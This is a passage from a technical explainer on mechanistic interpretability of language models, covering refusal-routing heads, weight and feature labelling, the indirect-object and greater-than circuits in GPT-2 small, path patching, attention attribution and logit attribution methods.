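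An intervention can also show that a label is too narrow. Frank averaged the difference between activations on sensitive and control prompts to obtain a "political" direction, then removed that direction while the models answered. If the direction carried only a warning that the subject was sensitive, removing it should have made Qwen3-8B stop refusing and answer accurately. The refusals did stop, but only 1% of its 96 answers were accurate. In 39% the model described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen, and in 20% it gave the wrong date. Frank attributes this to the direction also carrying facts about the events. Some of the damage may have come from the strength of the intervention, since another 19% of the answers were garbled. However, removing a direction for harmful requests from the same model produced no wrong events.

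There is only weak evidence for Frank's claim that other models answered accurately once the political direction was removed. Human reviewers judged 15 of 32 answers accurate (46.9%) with the direction in place and 17 of 32 (53.1%) without it.

### Testing labels on single weights

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, from the Weightpedia project, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim switch off a single weight and find the passages of ordinary text where the predictions change most. They show these passages to a language model, which writes up to 100 short Python functions that try to describe them. One function might return true whenever the current token is a digit.

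To score a function $f$, the researchers run the model with the weight switched on only where $f$ is true, and again with the weight switched on only where $f$ is false. Let $L_0$ be the loss of the intact model, $L_\varnothing$ the loss with the weight off everywhere, and $L_f$ and $L_{\neg f}$ the losses in the two partial runs. Then

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}, \qquad \text{inverse} = 1 - \frac{L_{\neg f} - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}$$

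$$\text{score} = \min(\text{recovery},\ 1 - \text{inverse})$$

The two halves of the score correspond to the first two conditions for a detector label. Recovery is high if most of the weight's effect on the loss occurs where the description applies, and the inverse is low if the weight has little effect elsewhere. Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. If switching it on only where $f$ is true lowers the loss to 2.001, recovery is 0.9. If switching it on only where $f$ is false lowers the loss to 2.008, the inverse is 0.2, and the score is 0.8.

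A description passes if it scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of the text. Coverage is limited because a function that is true everywhere would have perfect recovery. A function that is true at randomly chosen places scores roughly the fraction of the text it covers, so the limit keeps its score to about 0.5 at most.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used one slice of text to choose the best description for each weight, then tested that description on slices the language model had not seen. Under their strictest measure, a weight passed only if its average score over ten new slices was reliably high. The table gives the percentage of sampled nonzero weights that passed.

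| Model | Same text | One new slice | Ten new slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, short stories (Drori) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, short stories (Drori) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

On the text used to produce the descriptions, Pythia-70m looks about a third as interpretable as the sparse code model. On ten new slices of text, almost none of that interpretability remains. Someone who read only the passages behind a description would have missed this, because the descriptions fit those passages well.

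The models ranked in the same order whichever of the four language models wrote the descriptions, but the percentages varied by up to 30 points. The comparison between sparse and dense models is therefore more reliable than any single rate. The rates also depend on which weights one counts. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with large effects passed the strictest test. Weights with tiny effects are harder to judge because measurement noise can obscure the effects.

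The study also shows how much a neuron's label can leave out. One neuron in the code model is active mainly on numbers, so it could be labelled a "digit detector", but several of its nine input weights matter for different kinds of number, such as those with one, two or three digits. A neuron in Drori's sparse story model is most active on verbs of speech such as "whispered" and "announced". Some of its input weights raise its activation on those verbs. Others lower it on "thought" and "believed", an effect that the label "speech-verb detector" leaves out.

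The two quote neurons show a similar pattern. In the string-closing circuit, the weight from channel 207 to the double-quote neuron scores 0.99, and the weight from channel 205 to the single-quote neuron scores 0.98. Other weights into the same neurons score much lower, at 0.00 from channel 294 and 0.34 from channel 316. The descriptions of the neurons' inputs also mention specific contexts, including quotation marks in dictionaries and single-quoted items in lists. The circuit's own connections therefore score well on ordinary code, but other inputs also drive these neurons.

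One weight in the circuit makes the model less likely to predict a closing quotation mark while a string is still open. The best description that could refer only to the current token scored −0.98, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. A score below zero means that the description picks out the wrong places. When descriptions could also refer to the eight preceding tokens, the best score rose to 0.83. The weight had not changed, so a description can fail because of the limits of the language it is written in. These descriptions still can't express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person", so the method will miss some weights that have a clear role.

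Even a description that passes describes only when a weight matters, not what it does. "Inside an open string" could perfectly describe when this weight matters but leave out that it suppresses the closing mark. Finding that effect requires following the signal to the parts that receive it.

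## Routing: how a detected signal reaches the place where it is used

A model often detects something at one token and uses it at another. In the string-closing circuit, the neurons detect the type of quotation mark where the string opens, but the model predicts the closing mark several tokens later. Routing here means moving a signal between token positions, which only attention heads can do.

Researchers also use "routing" for the step that determines whether a detected signal has any effect. The models in Frank's probe experiments all carried a readable signal that a question was politically sensitive, yet some answered accurately and others repeated propaganda. This kind of routing determines whether the signal triggers a particular response, and a circuit could do it without moving anything between positions. A diagram may show either kind of routing as an arrow through an attention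 head.

### Where a head reads and what it carries

Let $x_i$ be the residual stream at position $i$. Leaving out a constant scaling factor, a head's attention score from position $i$ to position $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$$

A softmax turns the scores into weights, and the head adds up what it reads:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

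An earlier part of the model can affect an attention head through the head's query or keys, which change where it attends, or through its values, which change what information it copies from there.

A head's attention weights sum to one, so lowering the weight on one position raises the weights on others. Suppose a head splits its attention equally among three names. Lowering the scores of two names by 2 raises the third name's share from a third to about 0.79, although its own score has not changed. A well-known circuit in GPT-2 small relies on this effect.

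### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time, with an average lead of 3.56. A simple rule gives the right answer: find the names, drop any that occurs twice, and output the one left. Wang and colleagues propose a circuit of 26 heads that carries out this rule.

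Routing begins at "went", where previous-token heads record that the preceding token was "John". At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "John", and induction heads attend to "went", where the record matches the current name. Both groups appear to write the position of the first "John" into the residual stream. Induction heads usually promote the token they attend to, as in the "Mr Dursley" example, and here that token would be "went". In this circuit, their output instead serves as a pointer to the repeated name.

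At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend to the second "John" and copy the pointer from it. They write into the queries of the name-mover heads, so that those queries match "John" less well. The name movers therefore attend mostly to "Mary", copy that name and raise its logit.

| Class of head | Number | Active at | Attends mainly to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | "went" | First "John" |
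| Duplicate-token | 3 | Second "John" | First "John" |
| Induction | 4 | Second "John" | "went" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Final "to" | Second "John" |
| Name-mover | 3 | Final "to" | "Mary" |
| Negative name-mover | 2 | Final "to" | "Mary" |
| Backup name-mover | 8 | Final "to" | Varies from head to head |

The counts include one duplicate-token head and two induction heads with rather diffuse attention, which Wang and colleagues call "fuzzy".

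Negative name-mover heads attend to "Mary" as the name movers do but lower her logit. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging protects the model from large losses when it is wrong. They found the backup heads when they ablated all three name movers to check whether they had missed any. The logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. Four of the eight backup heads behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, and the remaining two favour "John". Wang and colleagues suggest that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, may have made the model robust in this way, but they didn't test this. An arrow from a backup head to the output therefore mostly represents what happens after an ablation, but a reader could easily mistake it for part of the normal computation.

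### What the S-inhibition heads send

The pointer could hold the name "John", the place where "John" first appeared, or both. To find out which, Wang and colleagues ran the model on altered sentences and patched the S-inhibition heads' outputs from those runs into runs on the original sentences. Some alterations replaced or swapped the names, and others swapped the positions of Mary and John. The table gives the resulting logit difference in favour of the correct name.

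| Name in the patched signal | Position unchanged | Position inverted |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Two independent effects account for most of this:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\, S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, S_{\text{tok}}$$

Here $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position and −1 for the inverted one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows. Position has more than twice as much effect as the name. When both are inverted, the model predicts "John" over "Mary" almost as strongly as it originally predicted "Mary" over "John".

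The position signal probably encodes relative position. When the researchers patched in signals from sentences with a longer opening but the same distance between the two "Johns", the logit difference barely changed, from 3.56 to 3.57. They also traced the position signal back to the duplicate-token and induction heads. Patching those heads with altered positions had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads, while changing only the name had less than 8%.

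An arrow labelled "John" from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers would mislead, because the signal is mostly a location. Wang and colleagues could not say exactly how the model encodes that location.

### Path patching and the arrows

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to measure the effect of one head on a chosen input of another. Ordinary activation patching would not have been enough to draw this circuit, because replacing a head's output changes everything downstream. A fall in the logit difference therefore doesn't show which later head used the signal.

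Suppose the question is whether head 8.6 (head 6 in layer 8, counting from zero) affects the query of head 9.9, a name mover. The method takes four runs of the model:

1. Run the model on a sentence with the same template but three unrelated names, so that no name repeats, and store the activations.
2. Run it on the original sentence and store those activations too.
3. Run the original sentence again with every head frozen at its stored output from that sentence, except 8.6, which gets its output from the three-name sentence. Save the query that 9.9 would compute.
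4. Run the original sentence once more, replacing only the query of 9.9 with the saved one, and measure the logit difference.

Freezing in step 3 stops the change from reaching head 9.9 through another head. If the logit difference falls in step 4, the path from head 8.6 to the query of head 9.9 carried something required for the task. Wang and colleagues averaged each measurement over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

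"Interpretability in the Wild" traced the circuit backwards from the output. Patching the path from each head to the logits greatly reduced the logit difference between the correct name and the repeated name for heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, the name movers, and greatly increased it for 10.7 and 11.10, the negative name movers. Patching paths into the name movers' queries then identified 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, the S-inhibition heads. When these four were patched together, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". Patching paths into the S-inhibition heads' values identified heads active at the second "John", including the induction heads. Patching paths into the induction heads' keys identified 2.2 and 4.11, the previous-token heads.

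Each arrow therefore represents a measured effect and ends at a specific query, key or value. The effects are "direct" only in a limited sense, because the method recomputes the MLPs and lets the effect pass through them. The diagram has no MLP nodes, so some arrows may hide work that an MLP does along the way. GPT-2 small still did the task well with any single MLP except the first ablated, but not with all the later ones ablated together.

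An arrow can also be missing because nobody looked for the connection. Wang and colleagues didn't search for heads that affect the name movers' values, because those values seemed to be copies of the names, and they skipped the keys for similar reasons. They also didn't inspect the weights of the duplicate-token heads to confirm that these heads detect repeats and copy positions, or work out why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do.

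The circuit predicts a weakness. If the model avoids whichever name is repeated, repeating "Mary" should make it less likely to choose "Mary". Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the rate at which the model preferred "John" from 0.7% to 23%. Adding a sentence about John instead lowered the rate to 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the increase. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of the test without the circuit. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the researchers' account doesn't cover.

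### Gates and amplifiers

The S-inhibition heads affect the answer mainly by redirecting other heads, so they barely appear in a search for heads that directly affect the logits. The same problem arises with the other sense of routing, where a detected topic may or may not trigger a refusal. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank searched the 1,152 attention heads of Qwen3-8B for those that push the model towards refusal when a topic is politically sensitive.

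Direct logit attribution ranked heads in the deepest layers highest, led by head 25 in layer 35. Head 17.17 (head 17 in layer 17) came 149th on 24 matched pairs of sensitive and control prompts. On 120 pairs it fell to 292nd, with less than 1% of the total. A second ranking, based on weakening a detection direction inside each head, placed 17.17 sixth. Frank patched the activations of the ten highest heads in the second ranking between the two prompts of each pair.

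The outcome measure for the patching test is how improbable the model finds the answer it would give to the control prompt. Write $\ell(s)$ for this quantity, in nats per token, when the model reads the sensitive prompt, and $\ell(c)$ when it reads the control. The gap $G = \ell(s) - \ell(c)$ reflects how far the sensitive topic has turned the model away from an ordinary answer. For a head $h$,

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\ell(s) - \ell(s;\, h \leftarrow c)}{G}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{\ell(c;\, h \leftarrow s) - \ell(c)}{G}$$

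where $h \leftarrow c$ means that the head gets its activation from the control prompt, and Frank averages over the pairs before dividing. Necessity is the share of the gap that disappears when the head behaves as if the topic were harmless. Sufficiency is the share that appears when only this head behaves as if the topic were sensitive.

Of the ten candidate heads, head 17.17 had the best combination of necessity (1.13%) and sufficiency (0.34%). Frank multiplied the two effects and compared the product with those from 10,000 versions of the data in which the signs of the results were flipped at random. None gave as large a product for any of the ten heads. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but the effect is tiny, since replacing head 17.17's activation leaves almost 99% of the gap in place.

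Frank calls 17.17 a gate, a part whose state influences whether a series of later parts, here the amplifier heads, becomes active. On sensitive prompts the gate attends to the sensitive word, and on the controls it attends to punctuation. The amplifiers attend mostly to formatting and position tokens, which fits the idea that they respond to the gate's output rather than to the topic itself. If so, where the gate attends determines whether a signal takes effect, and this one head does both kinds of routing.

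To test whether the later heads depend on the gate, Frank set the gate's output to zero and repeated the direct logit attribution for six of those heads.

| Later head | Change in its direct attribution to refusal |
|---|---|
| 22.7 | −0.028 |
| 23.2 | −0.020 |
| 22.5 | −0.006 |
| 22.4 | −0.004 |
| 23.3 | −0.002 |
| 22.6 | +0.018 |

Five of the six heads weakened, and two of them account for most of the loss. The sixth, 22.6, strengthened by nearly as much as the second-largest fall. In a smaller check on 20 pairs, removing the gate suppressed the later heads by 10.5% on average. Removing each of ten random heads at similar depths individually suppressed them by 3.9% on average and by 7.7% at most. The gate therefore has a larger effect than any of the random heads, although removing almost any head at these depths has some effect.

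Frank found candidates with the same kind of effect in two other models, at different locations.

| Model | Gate candidate | Necessity | Sufficiency | Later heads weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 17.17 | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 13.7 | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 13.2 | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

A diagram of Qwen3-8B built only from contributions to the output would omit the gate, head 17.17 in layer 17, which helps trigger deeper heads that push towards refusal. A diagram of the 100 heads with the most direct attribution would show many of those deeper heads but not the gate. Changing the definition of attribution doesn't help, since 17.17 ranked between 277th and 314th under four related definitions.

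The word "gate" can wrongly suggest a switch that everything must pass through. MLP blocks supply about 23% of the direct attribution on the 120 pairs, and about 61% on prompts that all concern one topic. On a different internal measure, patching the most important MLP layers had a larger effect than patching the gate. Frank draws this MLP pathway in parallel with the attention heads but has not broken it down into features. The patching test covered only ten heads, so a stronger gate could exist among the other 1,142.

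### Why a head attended where it did

Path patching and ablation can show that one head affects another's attention, but they don't identify which properties of the two tokens made them match. The first attribution graphs couldn't identify these properties either, because they hold attention patterns fixed. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that freezing these patterns and the normalisation factors makes the contributions between features linear, so they can be added up. Freezing the patterns also leaves the queries and keys out of the graph, so it doesn't show why a head attends to a particular token.

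*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph had a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output. It showed that the model produced "Sally" because it attended to the first "Sally", but not why it attended there instead of to "sad" or "visiting".

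Their remedy starts from the attention score, which multiplies the residual streams at the two positions. If sparse autoencoders break each stream into features, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_m \sum_n a_m\, b_n\, u_m^\top W_{QK}\, u_n + \text{terms with biases and errors}$$

Feature $m$ is active at the query position with strength $a_m$ and direction $u_m$, and feature $n$ at the key position with strength $b_n$ and direction $u_n$. Each term, called a query-key attribution, is the amount by which one pair of features raised or lowered the score.

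One also needs to know which heads matter for a given edge. Between features many layers apart, a signal can pass through an enormous number of chains of heads. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing features at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one attention layer. The share of head $h$ in an edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is then

$$a_s\, a_t\, \left(v_t^\top W_{OV}^h\, v_s\right) A_{ts}^h$$

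where $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the features' activations, $v_s$ and $v_t$ their directions, and $A_{ts}^h$ the head's attention from the target's position to the source's. The drawback is that contributions through the MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only near the prompt in question.

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that carry "Sally" forward score highly because they favour name tokens in general and names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed the "name of aunt/uncle" features in the keys of those heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and offered generic names for aunts. This required intervening on 3% to 10% of all heads. The researchers suspect that other heads compensated, much as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small. When they froze attention in the remaining heads, they needed fewer than half as many interventions to produce the same effect.

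The method also helped explain how Claude 3.5 Haiku checks facts. When asked to answer yes or no, the model answers "Yes" if the question is whether a banana is yellow and "No" if it is whether a banana is red. Kamath and colleagues found one set of heads that attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and another set that does so when they clash. The features arriving from "banana" were similar in both cases, and the main difference was which heads carried them. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries turned "Yes" into "No". They found no clear evidence for the mechanism one would expect, in which the model recalls the colour of bananas and compares it with the stated colour. A graph with frozen attention would have shown two similar sets of edges and would not have explained the opposite answers.

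Query-key attributions explain the score at one position, but attention to that position also depends on the scores at the others. In the example with three names, the third name's share of attention rose to 0.79 because the other two scores fell, so a list of the feature pairs behind its own score would be the same before and after. Kamath and colleagues can compute the attributions at the competing positions, but finding the ones that matter still takes manual inspection.

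*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) accounts for the competition between tokens for attention. The method splits a head's query-key matrix into pairs of directions, one on the query side and one on the key side, and calculates what each earlier component wrote along each direction. It then removes these contributions in order of estimated effect, largest first, recomputing the softmax after each removal, until the attention weight drops below a threshold. The removed contributions become the edges. This method needs no learned features, but its edges are harder to label. In an automated test, short descriptions fitted 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small better than they fitted random text, but only 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

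Because the method works on one prompt at a time, Franco and colleagues could compare indirect-object circuits across sentences. In GPT-2 small, the circuits differed markedly depending on which name came first. Wang and colleagues had averaged over sentences with both name orders, so their single diagram merges mechanisms that may be distinct. Across languages, the model's components were largely the same, but the signals passing between them often differed. A diagram of heads and unlabelled arrows would not show that difference.

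### Sparse attention features

A whole attention head, like a single neuron, can be a poor node in a circuit diagram because it may mix unrelated functions. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, cite an attempt to interpret the heads of GPT-2 that failed for more than 90% of them. They propose that attention has its own form of superposition, in which one head does several unrelated jobs and several heads share one job.

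Their Low-Rank Sparse Attention, the source of the triangular nodes in Neuronpedia's graphs, learns to reproduce an attention layer's output with far more heads, only a few of which are active at a time. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 small heads replace the 12 originals in each layer, and 64 are active at each token. Each small head reads a single number from every position and writes along a single direction. Its activation at position $i$ is

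$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, (w_v \cdot x_j)$$

where $w_v$ is the direction it reads. Every term in the sum belongs to one earlier token, so a researcher can see how much each token contributed.

One of these heads performs induction only for the word "you". Its query responds to the current token, for instance "thank", and its keys respond to a "you" that followed an earlier "thank". It reads the feature for "you" there and activates one that makes the model output "you". In the original model, two heads in layer 5 share this function almost equally, so a diagram of whole heads would need two nodes for it, each of which also does other things. About a quarter of the small heads in the study perform functions that several original heads share.

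In Llama-3.1-8B, different attention heads move different parts of the information about a number. For "36+62=", one head responds to a first number between 27 and 43, another to a last digit of 4, 5 or 6, and a third to a last digit of 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three. A single edge labelled "36" would correctly show what reaches the final token, but not how the heads divide the information.

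The heads carry simple information, but the way their reading positions are selected is not simple. When He and colleagues shrank the query-key side, performance dropped, so they had groups of small heads share full-sized query and key matrices. Kamath and colleagues saw something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where at least two independent pairs of features drew attention to "Sue" after "Aunt Mary". The Transformer Circuits Thread lists the number of dimensions needed for the query-key side of an attention feature as an open question, and both results suggest more than one.

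Another option is to retrain the model so that its attention becomes sparse. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that a version of GPT-2 retrained this way needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions than the dense original to account for 90% of the attribution along an edge. For the sentence "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads performed a task that the dense model spread across more than forty. Five heads are few enough to draw individually, but the diagram describes the retrained model, and the original may divide the task differently.

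## Output mapping: from an internal signal to a token

The string-closing diagram ends at channel 83, one step before the unembedding matrix. That matrix contains a direction for each token in the vocabulary, and a token's logit is the dot product of its direction with the normalised final residual stream. A component's output at the last position raises the logits of tokens whose directions it points towards and lowers the logits of tokens whose directions it points away from. Each output changes nearly every logit, but a node's label lists only a few of the affected tokens.

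### Direct logit attribution in full

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so researchers usually study the difference between two logits. Let $c_k$ be the vector that part $k$ adds to the residual stream at the last position, and let $u_a$ and $u_b$ be the unembedding directions of tokens $a$ and $b$. In GPT-2 small, the final normalisation subtracts the mean of the stream's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$ and multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor $\gamma$. The direct attribution of part $k$ is then

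$$D_k = (u_a - u_b)^\top\, \frac{\gamma \odot (c_k - \bar{c}_k)}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar{c}_k$ is the mean of the coordinates of $c_k$ and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The value of $\sigma$ comes from the whole stream in the actual run and stays fixed. The attributions therefore add up to the logit difference, apart from a constant due to learned biases. Recomputing $\sigma$ for each part separately would scale a faint write and a strong one to the same size, and the sum would no longer work.

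In an invented example, only two coordinates matter for the tokens "45" and "20", $u_{45} - u_{20} = (2, -1)$, and the normalisation divides by 2. Three parts write to those coordinates.

| Part | Writes | Product with (2, −1) | Direct attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP A | (3, −2) | 8 | +4 |
| MLP B | (2, 2) | 2 | +1 |
| Head C | (−1, 2) | −4 | −2 |
| Sum | (4, 2) | 6 | +3 |

The logit of "45" is 3 higher than that of "20", which makes "45" about 20 times as probable. Subtracting head C's term gives a lead of 5, but this is only an estimate of the lead without the head, because removing the head from the model would also change $\sigma$. If the divisor rose to 2.2, the lead would be 10/2.2, or about 4.5, even if the outputs of all later parts stayed the same. The scores also depend on which two tokens are compared. A part that raised both logits by 5 would score zero in this table, although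 it might be the reason that both tokens have higher logits than the rest of the vocabulary.

The divisor also differs from one generated token to the next. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) notes that this changes the size of the scores but not the ranking of heads within one step.

An attention head's output is a weighted sum over earlier tokens, so its attribution splits further into one term per source token. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) uses this split to study how models recall facts. Researchers also use direct attribution to decide which components to examine next. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) studies 50 small models that classify elliptic curves. The second layer's MLP contributed 7.5 times as much as an individual attention head on average, so the researchers then examined that MLP's neurons.

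### The greater-than circuit

GPT-2 small can complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a plausible two-digit ending. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, traced how it does so. Any ending above 32 is valid, so comparing two tokens would not capture the task. They instead measured

$$\sum_{y > Y} p_y - \sum_{y \le Y} p_y$$

where $Y$ is the last two digits of the starting year and $p_y$ is the probability of the ending $y$. Over 10,000 sentences with 120 different nouns, the model averaged 81.7%. Always answering "99" would also score well, so they checked that the cutoff moves with the starting year. The ending just above $Y$ was on average 6 percentage points more probable than the one just below it.

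To find the parts responsible, Hanna and colleagues used path patching with a second set of sentences in which the starting year ends in 01. A part that normally raises the probability of endings above 32 then does so for endings above 01, including wrong ones. When they patched each part's direct path to the logits, the results pointed to MLPs 8 to 11 and head 9.1. MLPs can't read from other positions, so the researchers looked for heads that supply them with the starting year. They found seven heads, including 9.1, that attend from the last position to the starting year.

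Multiplying these heads' outputs by the unembedding matrix gives the starting year a higher logit than any other token in the vocabulary. For a war that began in 1732, that token is "32", which is an invalid ending. Hanna and colleagues infer that the heads carry the year to the later MLPs. Someone who labelled the heads from their logits alone would call them "say 32" and mistakenly place these routing components in the output-mapping stage.

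The MLPs turn this signal into a preference for later years, but they do not all write it directly to the logits. The table shows how much performance fell when the researchers patched an MLP's direct path and when they patched its paths through later MLPs.

| MLP | Direct effect on the endings | Fall, direct path | Fall, indirect paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Concentrated at the starting year, with no preference for later ones | 14% | 39% |
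| 9 | Raises years after the start | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | Raises years after the start | 56% | 16% |

MLP 11 is in the last layer, so it can affect the output only directly. It raises the logits for roughly the first 50 years after the start year, which in effect sets a maximum length for the event.

Hanna and colleagues gave the real starting year only to the paths in their circuit and 01 to everything else. The score was 72.7%, about 89% of the full model's. When they gave 01 to the circuit and the real year to the rest, the score fell to −36.6%.

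No single neuron in MLP 10 can do the comparison, because a neuron's activation only scales the one direction it writes in, whereas the right set of endings changes with the starting year. Several neurons together can. Suppose one neuron raises all endings above 40 and is active for starting years from 30 onwards, while another raises all endings above 70 and is active from 60 onwards. A starting year of 35 activates only the first, but 65 activates both, so endings above 70 get the largest boost. More neurons would make the steps finer. In GPT-2 small, the ten most important of MLP 10's 3,072 neurons together roughly approximate greater-than, and adding more improves the approximation. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* looked for the same mechanism using learned features, some of which raise large numbers almost regardless of the starting year.

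Hanna and colleagues read most of these patterns without applying the final normalisation. When they repeated the neuron measurements with path patching, which includes the normalisation, only the magnitudes changed.

It is less clear how the MLPs read the starting year. The vectors entering them lie in order of year when plotted in two dimensions, which seems useful for comparing numbers, but removing those dimensions made little difference. Erasing all linearly readable information about the year from the heads' outputs lowered the score only to 64.7%.

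The circuit also runs on prompts where it gives the wrong answer. The correct completion of "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17" is a number smaller than 32, but GPT-2 small uses the same parts to predict a larger one. "Greater-than" is therefore a fair description of how the MLPs change the logits, but a poor guide to which prompts trigger that change.

### Features that promote a token

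Learned features raise the same labelling problem. *Circuit Tracing* distinguishes input features, which respond to particular tokens, from output features, which promote particular tokens and are labelled "say X". The graph for a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas has both kinds. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features, the model named other state capitals, and when they suppressed the "say a capital" features, it gave answers that were not capitals.

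A common way to find out what a feature promotes is to multiply its output direction by the unembedding matrix and list the highest-scoring tokens. This is a form of the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to something other than the final residual stream. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) shows that the list can be misleading, using two features from Gemma-2. The top tokens are all forms of "primary" for one feature and all forms of "hair" for the other. From these lists, one would naturally label the features "primary" and "hair" and assume that they do the same job for different words.

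Their two scores separate the features. The input score is the share of a feature's most strongly activating tokens that also appear among its top 20 logit-lens tokens. For the output score, the researchers strongly amplify the feature while the model reads "In my experience," and see whether those top tokens become likelier. If the best-placed of them has rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, then

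$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right) p, \qquad \text{output score} = P_{\text{amplified}} - P_{\text{normal}}$$

The "primary" feature, in layer 8, has an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. The "hair" feature, in layer 22, has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying "hair" by a suitable amount produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair. Amplifying "primary" had no effect at moderate strength, but at high strength it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary".

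The "primary" feature can change the output a good deal, but its output score does not reflect this because "school" is not one of the feature's top tokens. A low score means only that the feature does not promote its own top tokens.

Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of two Gemma-2 models. Features in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and the pattern reversed in the last third. Features in between scored low on both. Few features scored high on both, so a label that names only a topic usually leaves out which of the two roles the feature has.

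The difference matters when steering a model by amplifying features. On AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the benchmark score in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B from 0.293 to 0.546. In layer 31 the gain was smaller, from 0.387 to 0.470. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07 in both cases.

Automatic labelling tools have begun to take outputs into account. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) found that descriptions based on activating text often miss a feature's effect on the output, and that combining these descriptions with ones based on the tokens the feature promotes works best. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a feature that makes a model produce words related to reputation but has no simple description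 in terms of its inputs.

*Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) describes Neuronpedia's newer labelling method, which shows a language model the tokens a feature promotes and the tokens that come right after its strongest activations. The older method had labelled one feature as a mixture of locations, political words and code. That feature's top logits were all cities, and its new label is "cities". Another feature's label changed from "citation numbers" to "say 8" because an 8 followed each of its strongest activations.

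The evidence for the "say 8" feature is weaker than its label implies. Its top logits are unrelated to 8, so the label is based on the text that tends to follow where the feature is active, and a feature can be active before a token without directly promoting it. *Circuit Tracing* reports a mistake of this kind. The researchers first labelled one feature as representing sums ending in 5, because of what followed it in ordinary text. Plotting its activity over two-digit additions showed that it responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Other features receive its signal and promote the 5.

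The label "say X" can also suggest a single feature where there are many. The same researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. A box labelled "say during" would have to stand for a group of features, with different ones active on different prompts.

### Suppression

A model can also reach an answer by lowering the logits of the alternatives. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes attention heads that do this in a model trained to place digits in a grid, as in Sudoku. One head attends to a block of columns. If a digit is already in a column, the head lowers that digit's logit in every cell of that column and slightly raises it in the block's other columns. If the digit is absent, the head raises its logit throughout the column. Much of the effect comes from the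 negative contributions. The negative name movers in GPT-2 small, by contrast, lower the logit of the right answer.

A fall in a token's probability is not enough to show suppression, because probabilities must sum to one. If two tokens each have a logit of 2 and all other tokens have negligible probability, each of the two has a probability of about 50%. Raising the first token's logit to 4 cuts the second token's probability to about 12%, even though the second token's logit is still 2.

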